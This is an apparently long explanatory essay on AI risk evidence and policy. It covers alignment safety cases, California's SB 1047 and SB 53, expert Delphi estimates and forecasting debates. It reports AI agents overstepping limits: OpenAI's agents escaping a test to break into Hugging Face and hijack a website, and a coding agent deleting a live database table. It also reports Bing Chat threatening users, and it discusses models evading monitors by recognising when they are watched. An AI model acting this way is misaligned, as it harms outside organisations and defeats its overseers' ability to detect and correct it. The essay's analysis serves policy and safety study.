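A company has to argue for such a rating from several kinds of evidence because it cannot rely on a count of past catastrophes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to collect this evidence: running fixed tests, watching what models do in real work, and using other AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI compared some of its tests with real use and found that models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in practice. Test scores therefore have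 some value for comparing models, even if they do not predict how often a model will misbehave.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a structured argument of this sort a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as something to aspire to, and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. One example of what such an argument must establish comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that OpenAI has engaged to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

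- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about doing it, monitors would notice.

If all four claims were well supported, "low" would be a reasonable conclusion. But the claims are less independent than they look. No developer knows the real figures, but suppose a subversive model had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three checks (tests, monitoring of internal use and inspection of its reasoning). If the checks were independent, it would get past all three once in a thousand times. If one skill, such as recognising when people are watching, defeated all three, the chance could be close to one in ten.

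Readers of a safety report can check whether its argument is coherent and agrees with the published results. They usually can't inspect the training data, search the records of internal use, or find out how much misbehaviour the monitors missed. Even outside evaluators may be unable to publish everything they find. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the omissions affect its conclusions.

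The word "low" is also ambiguous. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they jointly wrote of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. "Low" can cover an even wider range in relative terms. One reader might take it to mean a chance of one in a thousand per year, and another one in a million. In the invented comparison between deleted data and a misalignment catastrophe, those two readings put the risks in opposite orders, so a reader could accept Anthropic's rating and still not know which risk should come first.

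## California's AI laws and the demand for evidence of harm

California's politicians had to decide how much evidence of a danger the state needs before it regulates AI companies. OpenAI faces a similar question, which it can settle for itself, when it decides how well it must be able to measure a risk before setting a threshold. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill intended to prevent AI catastrophes, and wrote that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower law that mainly requires AI companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

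### What SB 1047 would have done

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, aimed it at models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. He wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon built with a model's help, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also summarises the earlier bill. That bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to be able to shut it down completely. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance. If a model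 killed someone or damaged property, the developer could have faced a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, rising to 30 percent for repeat offences.

Eight Californian members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill. They said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties or helped create harmful weapons.

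In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. It would have imposed strict rules on harmless uses of a large model and exempted a small model that might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules informed by analysis of how AI's capabilities were developing, which would not require evidence that people had already been harmed.

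Newsom also said that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI. He had therefore approved laws on known harms while vetoing one on catastrophic harm. Measurability bias would produce this pattern, but Newsom's letter gives other explanations. He considered the size threshold badly designed, and he did not want to hold back innovation in a state that was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener denied that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence. He also complained that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

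### The case for a high standard

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, is the best-known statement of the case for waiting. They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting a "highly committal" policy to address it. A ban or a licensing system is committal because it is expensive and hard to undo, and because companies that have adapted to it may lobby to keep it.

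Bommasani and colleagues also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with older technology. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, restricting it protects nobody. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a much stricter test, arguing that governments should not depart from existing regulation at all until they understand marginal risk. The 2024 statement set its high standard only for highly committal policies, which left room for less committal ones.

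Bommasani and a larger group developed the argument in *Science* in 2025. They wrote that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for instance through more disclosure by AI companies and legal protection for independent researchers. In this version of the argument, a lack of evidence is a reason for governments to adopt such measures.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, and they recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks. A resilient society can absorb and recover from a shock, whatever its cause.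 For example, a hospital that can operate for a week without its computers is safer from cyberattacks, whether a person or an AI agent carries them out.

In their view, drastic measures to control a superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A government that restricted powerful AI to a few approved companies might concentrate wealth and power in those companies without preventing any harm.

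The essay also describes a measurability bias that makes AI look more important than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law in a form that is easy to mark. Drafting a legal filing is closer to what lawyers do, but it is much harder to test because it has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI researchers consistently overestimate AI's practical effects because they concentrate on benchmarks. Someone who fears AI because of its exam results may be overestimating its effects in the same way.

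Resilience is a good answer to harms from which society can recover, but a weaker one to loss of control, which people may never be able to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. That view has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in shows that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still evaluating it, though the damage was too limited to refute their forecast.

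### Why the existing evidence may mislead

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that policy needs evidence, but argues that the evidence available about AI is skewed, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect certain risks.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on what caused it, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

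Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, but the trained model still associates different groups with different qualities in subtler ways. A test that counted hostile statements would show an improvement without detecting these associations.

Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger as an example of a harm without a precedent. It flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine flights were weak evidence of safety. By the formula for clean records, a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 5 percent of the time. The whole shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without a disaster, which lowers the upper bound on the chance of failure per flight only to about 12 percent.

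Casper and colleagues also point to the AI industry's influence on research. They found that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's, and quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without reasonably positive evidence.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks, because by 1965 researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. The tobacco history shows that people sometimes call for more research in bad faith, but not that everyone who calls for more research on AI is doing so.

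The paper is also somewhat unfair to Newsom. It presents him, like Lofgren, as opposing SB 1047 because nobody had yet observed the risks, and leaves out his statement that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But another of its examples does give reason to be suspicious of the slogan. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. A demand for evidence can therefore obstruct even rules about well-studied harms.

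These biases can distort estimates of risk in different directions. Concealed accidents make AI look safer than it is, while benchmarks that exaggerate what AI can do in practice may make some dangers look larger than they are.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues therefore propose that the first AI rules should generate information. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of scientific understanding can justify delaying a ban, but it can't justify delaying a labeling requirement in the same way, because labels help supply the missing information.

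The distinction also changes the argument about size thresholds. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger. When a threshold is used only to decide which companies must register their models, a mistake causes some unnecessary paperwork, whereas the same mistake in a rule about which models a company may release could keep a useful product off the market.

They list 15 objectives. Nine would require developers to document things such as risk assessments, security measures or procedures for shutting a model down. Others would give outsiders access to the documents, protect whistleblowers or require reports of incidents. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the objectives in February 2025 and partly met five. The United States fully met only one, by having a national AI safety institute. No country they examined let courts compare a company's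 safety documents with those of its competitors.

One objection is that the rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. But that also weakens the case for the rules, because requiring companies to do what they already do will produce little new information. The rules' value would come from making the companies' documents comparable and from covering companies that had promised nothing.

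The other objection is that disclosure might lead to stricter regulation later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They are right as long as the information is representative. But companies will report what the forms ask about. If the forms ask only about injuries, the state will have good figures on injuries and may treat them as a measure of overall danger, as BP did.

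### Disclosure or restriction

Suppose a state is considering a restriction on AI that would cost $10 billion. The restriction would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion if the pessimists are right, and nothing if the optimists are right. If the state gives the pessimists a one-in-ten chance, the expected benefit is $5 billion, half the cost, so the state should not impose the restriction yet.

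Suppose that a reporting law would cost $100 million and reveal whether the pessimists were right in time for the state to act. In one case out of ten, the state would learn that they were right, impose the restriction and gain a net $40 billion. The reporting law would therefore be worth $4 billion on average, 40 times its cost. Even with only a one-in-ten chance of producing decisive evidence, it would be worth $400 million.

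The figures are invented, but they show why someone can consistently oppose a restriction and support disclosure. Given the state's uncertainty, disclosure is worth requiring but the restriction is not. To justify the restriction immediately, the state would have to give the pessimists more than a one-in-five chance of being right. Pointing out that the evidence is biased doesn't establish that the chance is that high, so anyone who wants restrictions now needs a separate argument that the danger is large enough.

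The argument made by Casper and colleagues supports SB 1047's audits, written protocols and whistleblower protections. It does not by itself support the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, or its large penalties. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to delay rules of this kind.

The reporting law in the example is useful only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe. If AI capabilities improve suddenly, the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. The Assembly committee's analysis discusses this "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act early may choose useless measures, but if they wait, it may be too late to do anything. Process rules ease the dilemma but can't remove it, because a state that has collected reports must still decide when it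 has enough evidence to act.

### How SB 53 settled the dispute

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a policy. Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy, was one of the group's three leaders, and Bommasani was one of the main writers of its report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would decide how to manage risks but would have to disclose what they did so that others could check.

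The group kept the 2024 statement's emphasis on marginal risk. But it also drew on the history of tobacco, much as Casper and colleagues did, to argue that companies should have to share what they know about their products' dangers. According to another California State Senate press release, the group reported that evidence for some catastrophic risks, including loss of control and AI helping novices with weapons, had grown even between its draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. The two sides of the dispute over evidence had by then come close to agreeing on disclosure.

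Wiener wrote SB 53 to put many of the recommendations into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
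- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not require such an incident to have happened before. The legislature thus rejected the idea that a risk needs a record of past harm before the law can address it.

The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that make models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These confidential summaries may be the most useful part of the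 law for studying misalignment, because the framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

SB 53 meets the 15 objectives of Casper and colleagues unevenly:

| Objective | Does SB 53 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Government institute for AI risks | No |
| Registration of advanced models | No |
| Basic information about models | Partly: intended uses, but not the scale of training |
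| Internal risk assessments | Yes, for catastrophic risks, by methods the company chooses |
| Independent risk assessments | Partly: companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Plans to reduce risks | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| Monitoring reports after release | No |
| Documented security measures | Yes |
| Documented use of computing power | No |
| Documented shutdown procedures | No |
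| Access to documents | Partly: companies may redact what they publish |
| Comparison of documents in court | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who deal with serious safety risks |
| Incident reporting | Yes, for a narrow class of incidents |

The law still selects models by computing power, a method Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few models were thought to exceed the threshold. Newsom may have signed the bill because he considered a crude threshold acceptable when it triggers disclosure, or simply because the new bill was weaker overall.

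Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties.

### The incidents that did not count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

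| Incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its internal parameters) without permission | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

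*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Mission Local adds that the law also did not cover later disclosures that models from Anthropic and Meta had gained access to other organisations' systems, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May.

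KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a hacking test is not obviously a test of whether a model deceives its developer. This distinction would matter only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The law has no general category for a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company.

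SB 1047 might have covered the break-in. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not demonstrably increase that risk.

In response to the bill's opponents, legislators had narrowed some of SB 53's reporting categories to incidents that caused harm. This conflicts with the law's purpose, because a state that wants evidence about catastrophes before they happen can't rely mainly on reports of deaths. There is a reasonable case for the change, since companies and courts can agree more easily on whether someone was injured than on whether something dangerous nearly happened. But it introduces measurability bias into the reporting categories, even though the law's definition of catastrophic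 risk avoids it. Avoiding this mistake would also have cost companies little, since an extra report is far less expensive for them than a restriction on their models.

The public has little way to judge how the law is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised annual report until 2027. At the end of November 2026 there were therefore no official totals, and no enforcement action seems to have become public. Companies may have complied, or they may have broken the law without being caught. KQED asks how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that kept quiet about it, but there are no official figures on this.

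In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

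On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Eight days earlier, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) had written in *Trust but Verify* that once-hypothetical risks had become documented concerns, and that California needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. The state seems to be moving from requiring disclosure towards setting substantive rules, as Casper and colleagues thought might happen if the evidence was persuasive. But much of the new evidence came from journalists and companies' voluntary disclosures, and SB 53 did not require anyone to report the break-ins that made the danger visible.

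### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that speculation about human extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, vivid stories about the future lead people to give unmeasured risks too much weight, at the expense of those who suffer from discrimination or fraud now.

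Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The researchers then asked the participants how worried they were about various risks.

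Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. The samples were large enough that Hoes and Gilardi would very probably have found a large drop in that concern if the headlines had caused one. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, an experiment has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one eighth of a standard deviation.

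The experiments are good evidence against the claim that people can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. But years of news coverage might have effects that a few headlines do not, and participants could call every risk serious without giving anything up. Legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money, so what they spend on catastrophic risks may come from work on discrimination, even if everyone involved cares about both. Researchers could test this more directly by asking participants to divide a fixed budget, or by tracing what funders and legislatures cut when they began to spend more on catastrophic risks.

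California's record in 2024 does not fit well with the complaint that attention to catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms. SB 1047, the bill on catastrophe, attracted enormous attention but failed, while the bills on known risks became law. Legislators might have passed more bills on present harms if they had spent less time on SB 1047, but a single year is not enough to check that.

SB 53 covers almost no routine agent accidents. Its threshold for property damage is $1 billion from a single incident, so a company whose agents destroyed $50,000 worth of customer data in each of 20,000 separate incidents would not reach it. This focus on catastrophe need not be a bias, since customers can already sue over lost data and companies have commercial reasons to prevent it. An AI developer has weaker reasons to protect society from a disaster that could cost far more than the developer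 is worth.

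## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe where no frequencies exist

California's legislature defined catastrophic risk without having to estimate its likelihood, but a government that divides a budget between AI risks needs at least a rough probability for each. If it has no past cases to count, it can use expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability judgements from specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists compared 24 AI risks, from discrimination to misalignment.

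### Who answered, and how

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. In the later rounds, participants saw the distribution of the group's answers and the comments behind them. The survey form was already filled in with their previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

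The team emailed people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, posted a public form and approached professional networks. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team could track responses only for the 826 people it had emailed or others had nominated, of whom 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. As many as 109 panel members may therefore have come through the form and the networks, where nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation.

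People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about its dangers. If the 163 who responded put the chance of some catastrophe at 20 percent on average, and the 663 who didn't would have said 5 percent, the average for everyone invited would be about 8 percent. These percentages are invented, but with such a low response rate, self-selection could easily move the average estimate of a risk across 10 percent.

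Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of self-declared experts ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, with 125 for misalignment. People who choose to specialise in a danger may think it larger than others do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. This difference doesn't show which group is right about AI, since specialists may know something the forecasters don't.

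### Five levels of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
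| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

An expert who expected any one of these harms to reach the top level could call the risk catastrophic. But the entries on that level are far from equivalent. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million. At that rate, preventing a million deaths is worth more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The top level also includes all larger death tolls, up to human extinction.

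Financial losses could also reach the threshold without any single disaster. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the damage from biased AI systems below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so an expert who added up the years could count ordinary discrimination as a catastrophe. The team had originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some harms already cost more than that every year. The change left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion.

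Saeri and colleagues caution that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, for instance if financial harm was easy to quantify. Measurability bias could thus have affected an exercise that might correct it. A focus on financial harm would probably have raised the estimates, because a $100 billion loss is the easiest way to reach the top level. A reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean a million deaths could badly misunderstand what the panel expected.

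### What the panel estimated

The experts considered two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add nothing new to deal with AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. These are the five with the highest average severity, and misalignment:

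| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

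Misalignment thus missed the top five for severity, even though its chance of catastrophe was higher than that of false information. AI failures due to a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to routine agent accidents, were also outside the top five and had a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe with mitigations. Besides the three risks in the table, only environmental harm and inequality stayed above 10 percent with mitigations. No risk fell below 5 percent.

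The order depends on which column we use, because average severity treats each step on the scale as equally large. Suppose one expert assigns probabilities of 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 percent to the five levels, from lowest to highest, and another assigns 0, 5, 50, 40 and 5 percent. Both averages are 3.45, but the first expert considers a catastrophe four times as likely as the second does. The chance of the top level is more useful for comparing expected losses, since that level contains nearly all the possible damage.

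The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from a malicious person or a misaligned system, so a single misalignment catastrophe could count under two headings. One expert counted a routine accident as misalignment. A coding agent had deleted a table from a company's live database while working through its own checklist, and the expert wrote that the AI's goal conflicted with a human one. The damage was small, but the expert wrote that the same mistake would "cause mayhem" in an aviation authority's passenger records.

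The percentages can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe without knowing how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. But if the same events lay behind all the estimated risks, the combined chance might be little more than 21.5 percent, the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn against inferring a high one.

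Each percentage is an average, which can hide disagreement. If 80 of 100 experts say 5 percent and 20 say 80 percent, the average is 20 percent, which none of them gave. The panel did disagree sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, and more so for misalignment and other risks without historical rates. The study's 95 percent interval for the 21.5 percent average is 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it would be just as narrow if they all shared a mistake.

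### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not be guided by such estimates. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record. They think all three fail for human extinction or a comparable disaster, which is a higher threshold than the Delphi panel's. Their case for restraint in AI policy rests partly on the limits of benchmarks.

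Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one being forecast. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20 percent if it chose a different set. The choice is harder for political events. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro, they could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

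A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that devastated the whole planet, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how frequency declines with size and can extrapolate to large impacts. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Small AI accidents have no such relation to large ones. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

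That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive. They gave these probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
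|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, and the estimates of a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, not based on any quantitative model.

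These figures don't contradict the Delphi panel's much higher ones, because they are for different events. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030, but with a threshold of 800 million deaths. Someone who quotes 21.5 percent in an argument about extinction is using an estimate of a different event.

### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, to challenge the idea that the forecasters who have been right most often should be trusted. Each predicts a separate set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

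The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability *p* is below G's floor of *ε* = 0.01, G's score is worse on average by (*ε* − *p*)². Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage is

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³ ÷ 3, or about 0.0000003.

Luck makes individual scores vary by far more than G's disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so after *N* events luck moves the average by about √(0.1 ÷ *N*). This shrinks to the size of G's disadvantage only when *N* is about a trillion. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, *N* must be about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare risks.

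The arithmetic is right, but the size of the answer depends on the set-up. If F and G predict the same events, luck affects both almost equally, and they differ only on the rare events. F then has about a 95 percent chance of scoring better after roughly 100,000 events, under either scoring rule. If all the events have true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 are enough. The bound for clean records is an even simpler check. If G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, G's estimates are probably too high.

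A forecasting website could collect 300 such events, so it is possible in principle to detect whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks. But a forecaster's good record on coups, earthquakes and bank failures would be weak evidence that they could predict an AI catastrophe. The missing reference class is therefore the more serious problem, and the calculation about F and G adds little to it.

The calculation also matters less for the Delphi panel, which gave probabilities well above 1 percent for events within five years. If there is no catastrophe by September 2030, the panel will look too pessimistic, but this won't be conclusive. Even with 18 independent risks of 10 percent each, there would be a 15 percent chance that nothing happens, and the chance would be higher if the risks tended to occur together. People may also disagree about whether a "global breakdown of truth and trust" has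 occurred.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People often enter AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and in some circles a high estimate of doom has become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons to expect underestimates, but set them aside because people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That rule is defensible for legislation, but a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to adjust an estimate up or down.

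### What is left without a number

A government that refuses to state a probability still has to act, and its actions imply something about the probability. In the invented comparison between data loss and misalignment, a company that funds only the risk with the larger expected loss, and chooses data loss, is acting as if the annual chance of a misalignment catastrophe were below one in 25,000. Its directors may never have discussed that figure, but writing it down would at least let a colleague ask why they believed it.

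Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented below the essay that someone who thinks the risk cannot be estimated can't be confident that a policy would raise it. The reader has a point, although one can sometimes know whether a policy would raise or lower a risk without knowing how large the risk is.

But a decision usually implies only a limit on the probability. The company's budget is equally consistent with one in 30,000 and one in a billion. It may not imply even a limit if the directors know of no safeguard that works, or think they have no right to impose one. The reply therefore shows that nobody can avoid taking some position on the probability, but not that a panel's average would improve the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of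 estimates, which an analyst can look for without settling on a single probability.

Defenders of forecasting also point out that numbers reveal disagreements that a word like "low" would hide. Once two people know that one of them means 10 percent and the other means one in a million, they can look for an earlier event on which they also differ, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid for a day. If one expects such an attack within five years and the other thinks it almost impossible, they will learn something whether or not it happens by then.

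The tournament supports part of this argument. Its forecasts revealed an enormous disagreement but did not resolve it. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to general differences in worldview that went beyond AI. People can also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the chance of doom at 15 percent and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't use that word for anything above about a thousandth of her figure. They conclude that quantification is a charade, but without her number, nobody would have known how much her idea of optimism differed from theirs.

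Another reader raised a problem with baselines that directly affects the Delphi study. To know how much a policy would change a risk, policymakers need to know what the risk would be without it. With asteroids, the baseline is what happens if nobody intervenes. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of building a product people will buy, so it is unclear what "no mitigation" would mean. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their two scenarios brief and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The fall in estimated misalignment risk from about 17 to 9 percent is therefore poor evidence of what any particular safeguard would achieve.

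### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

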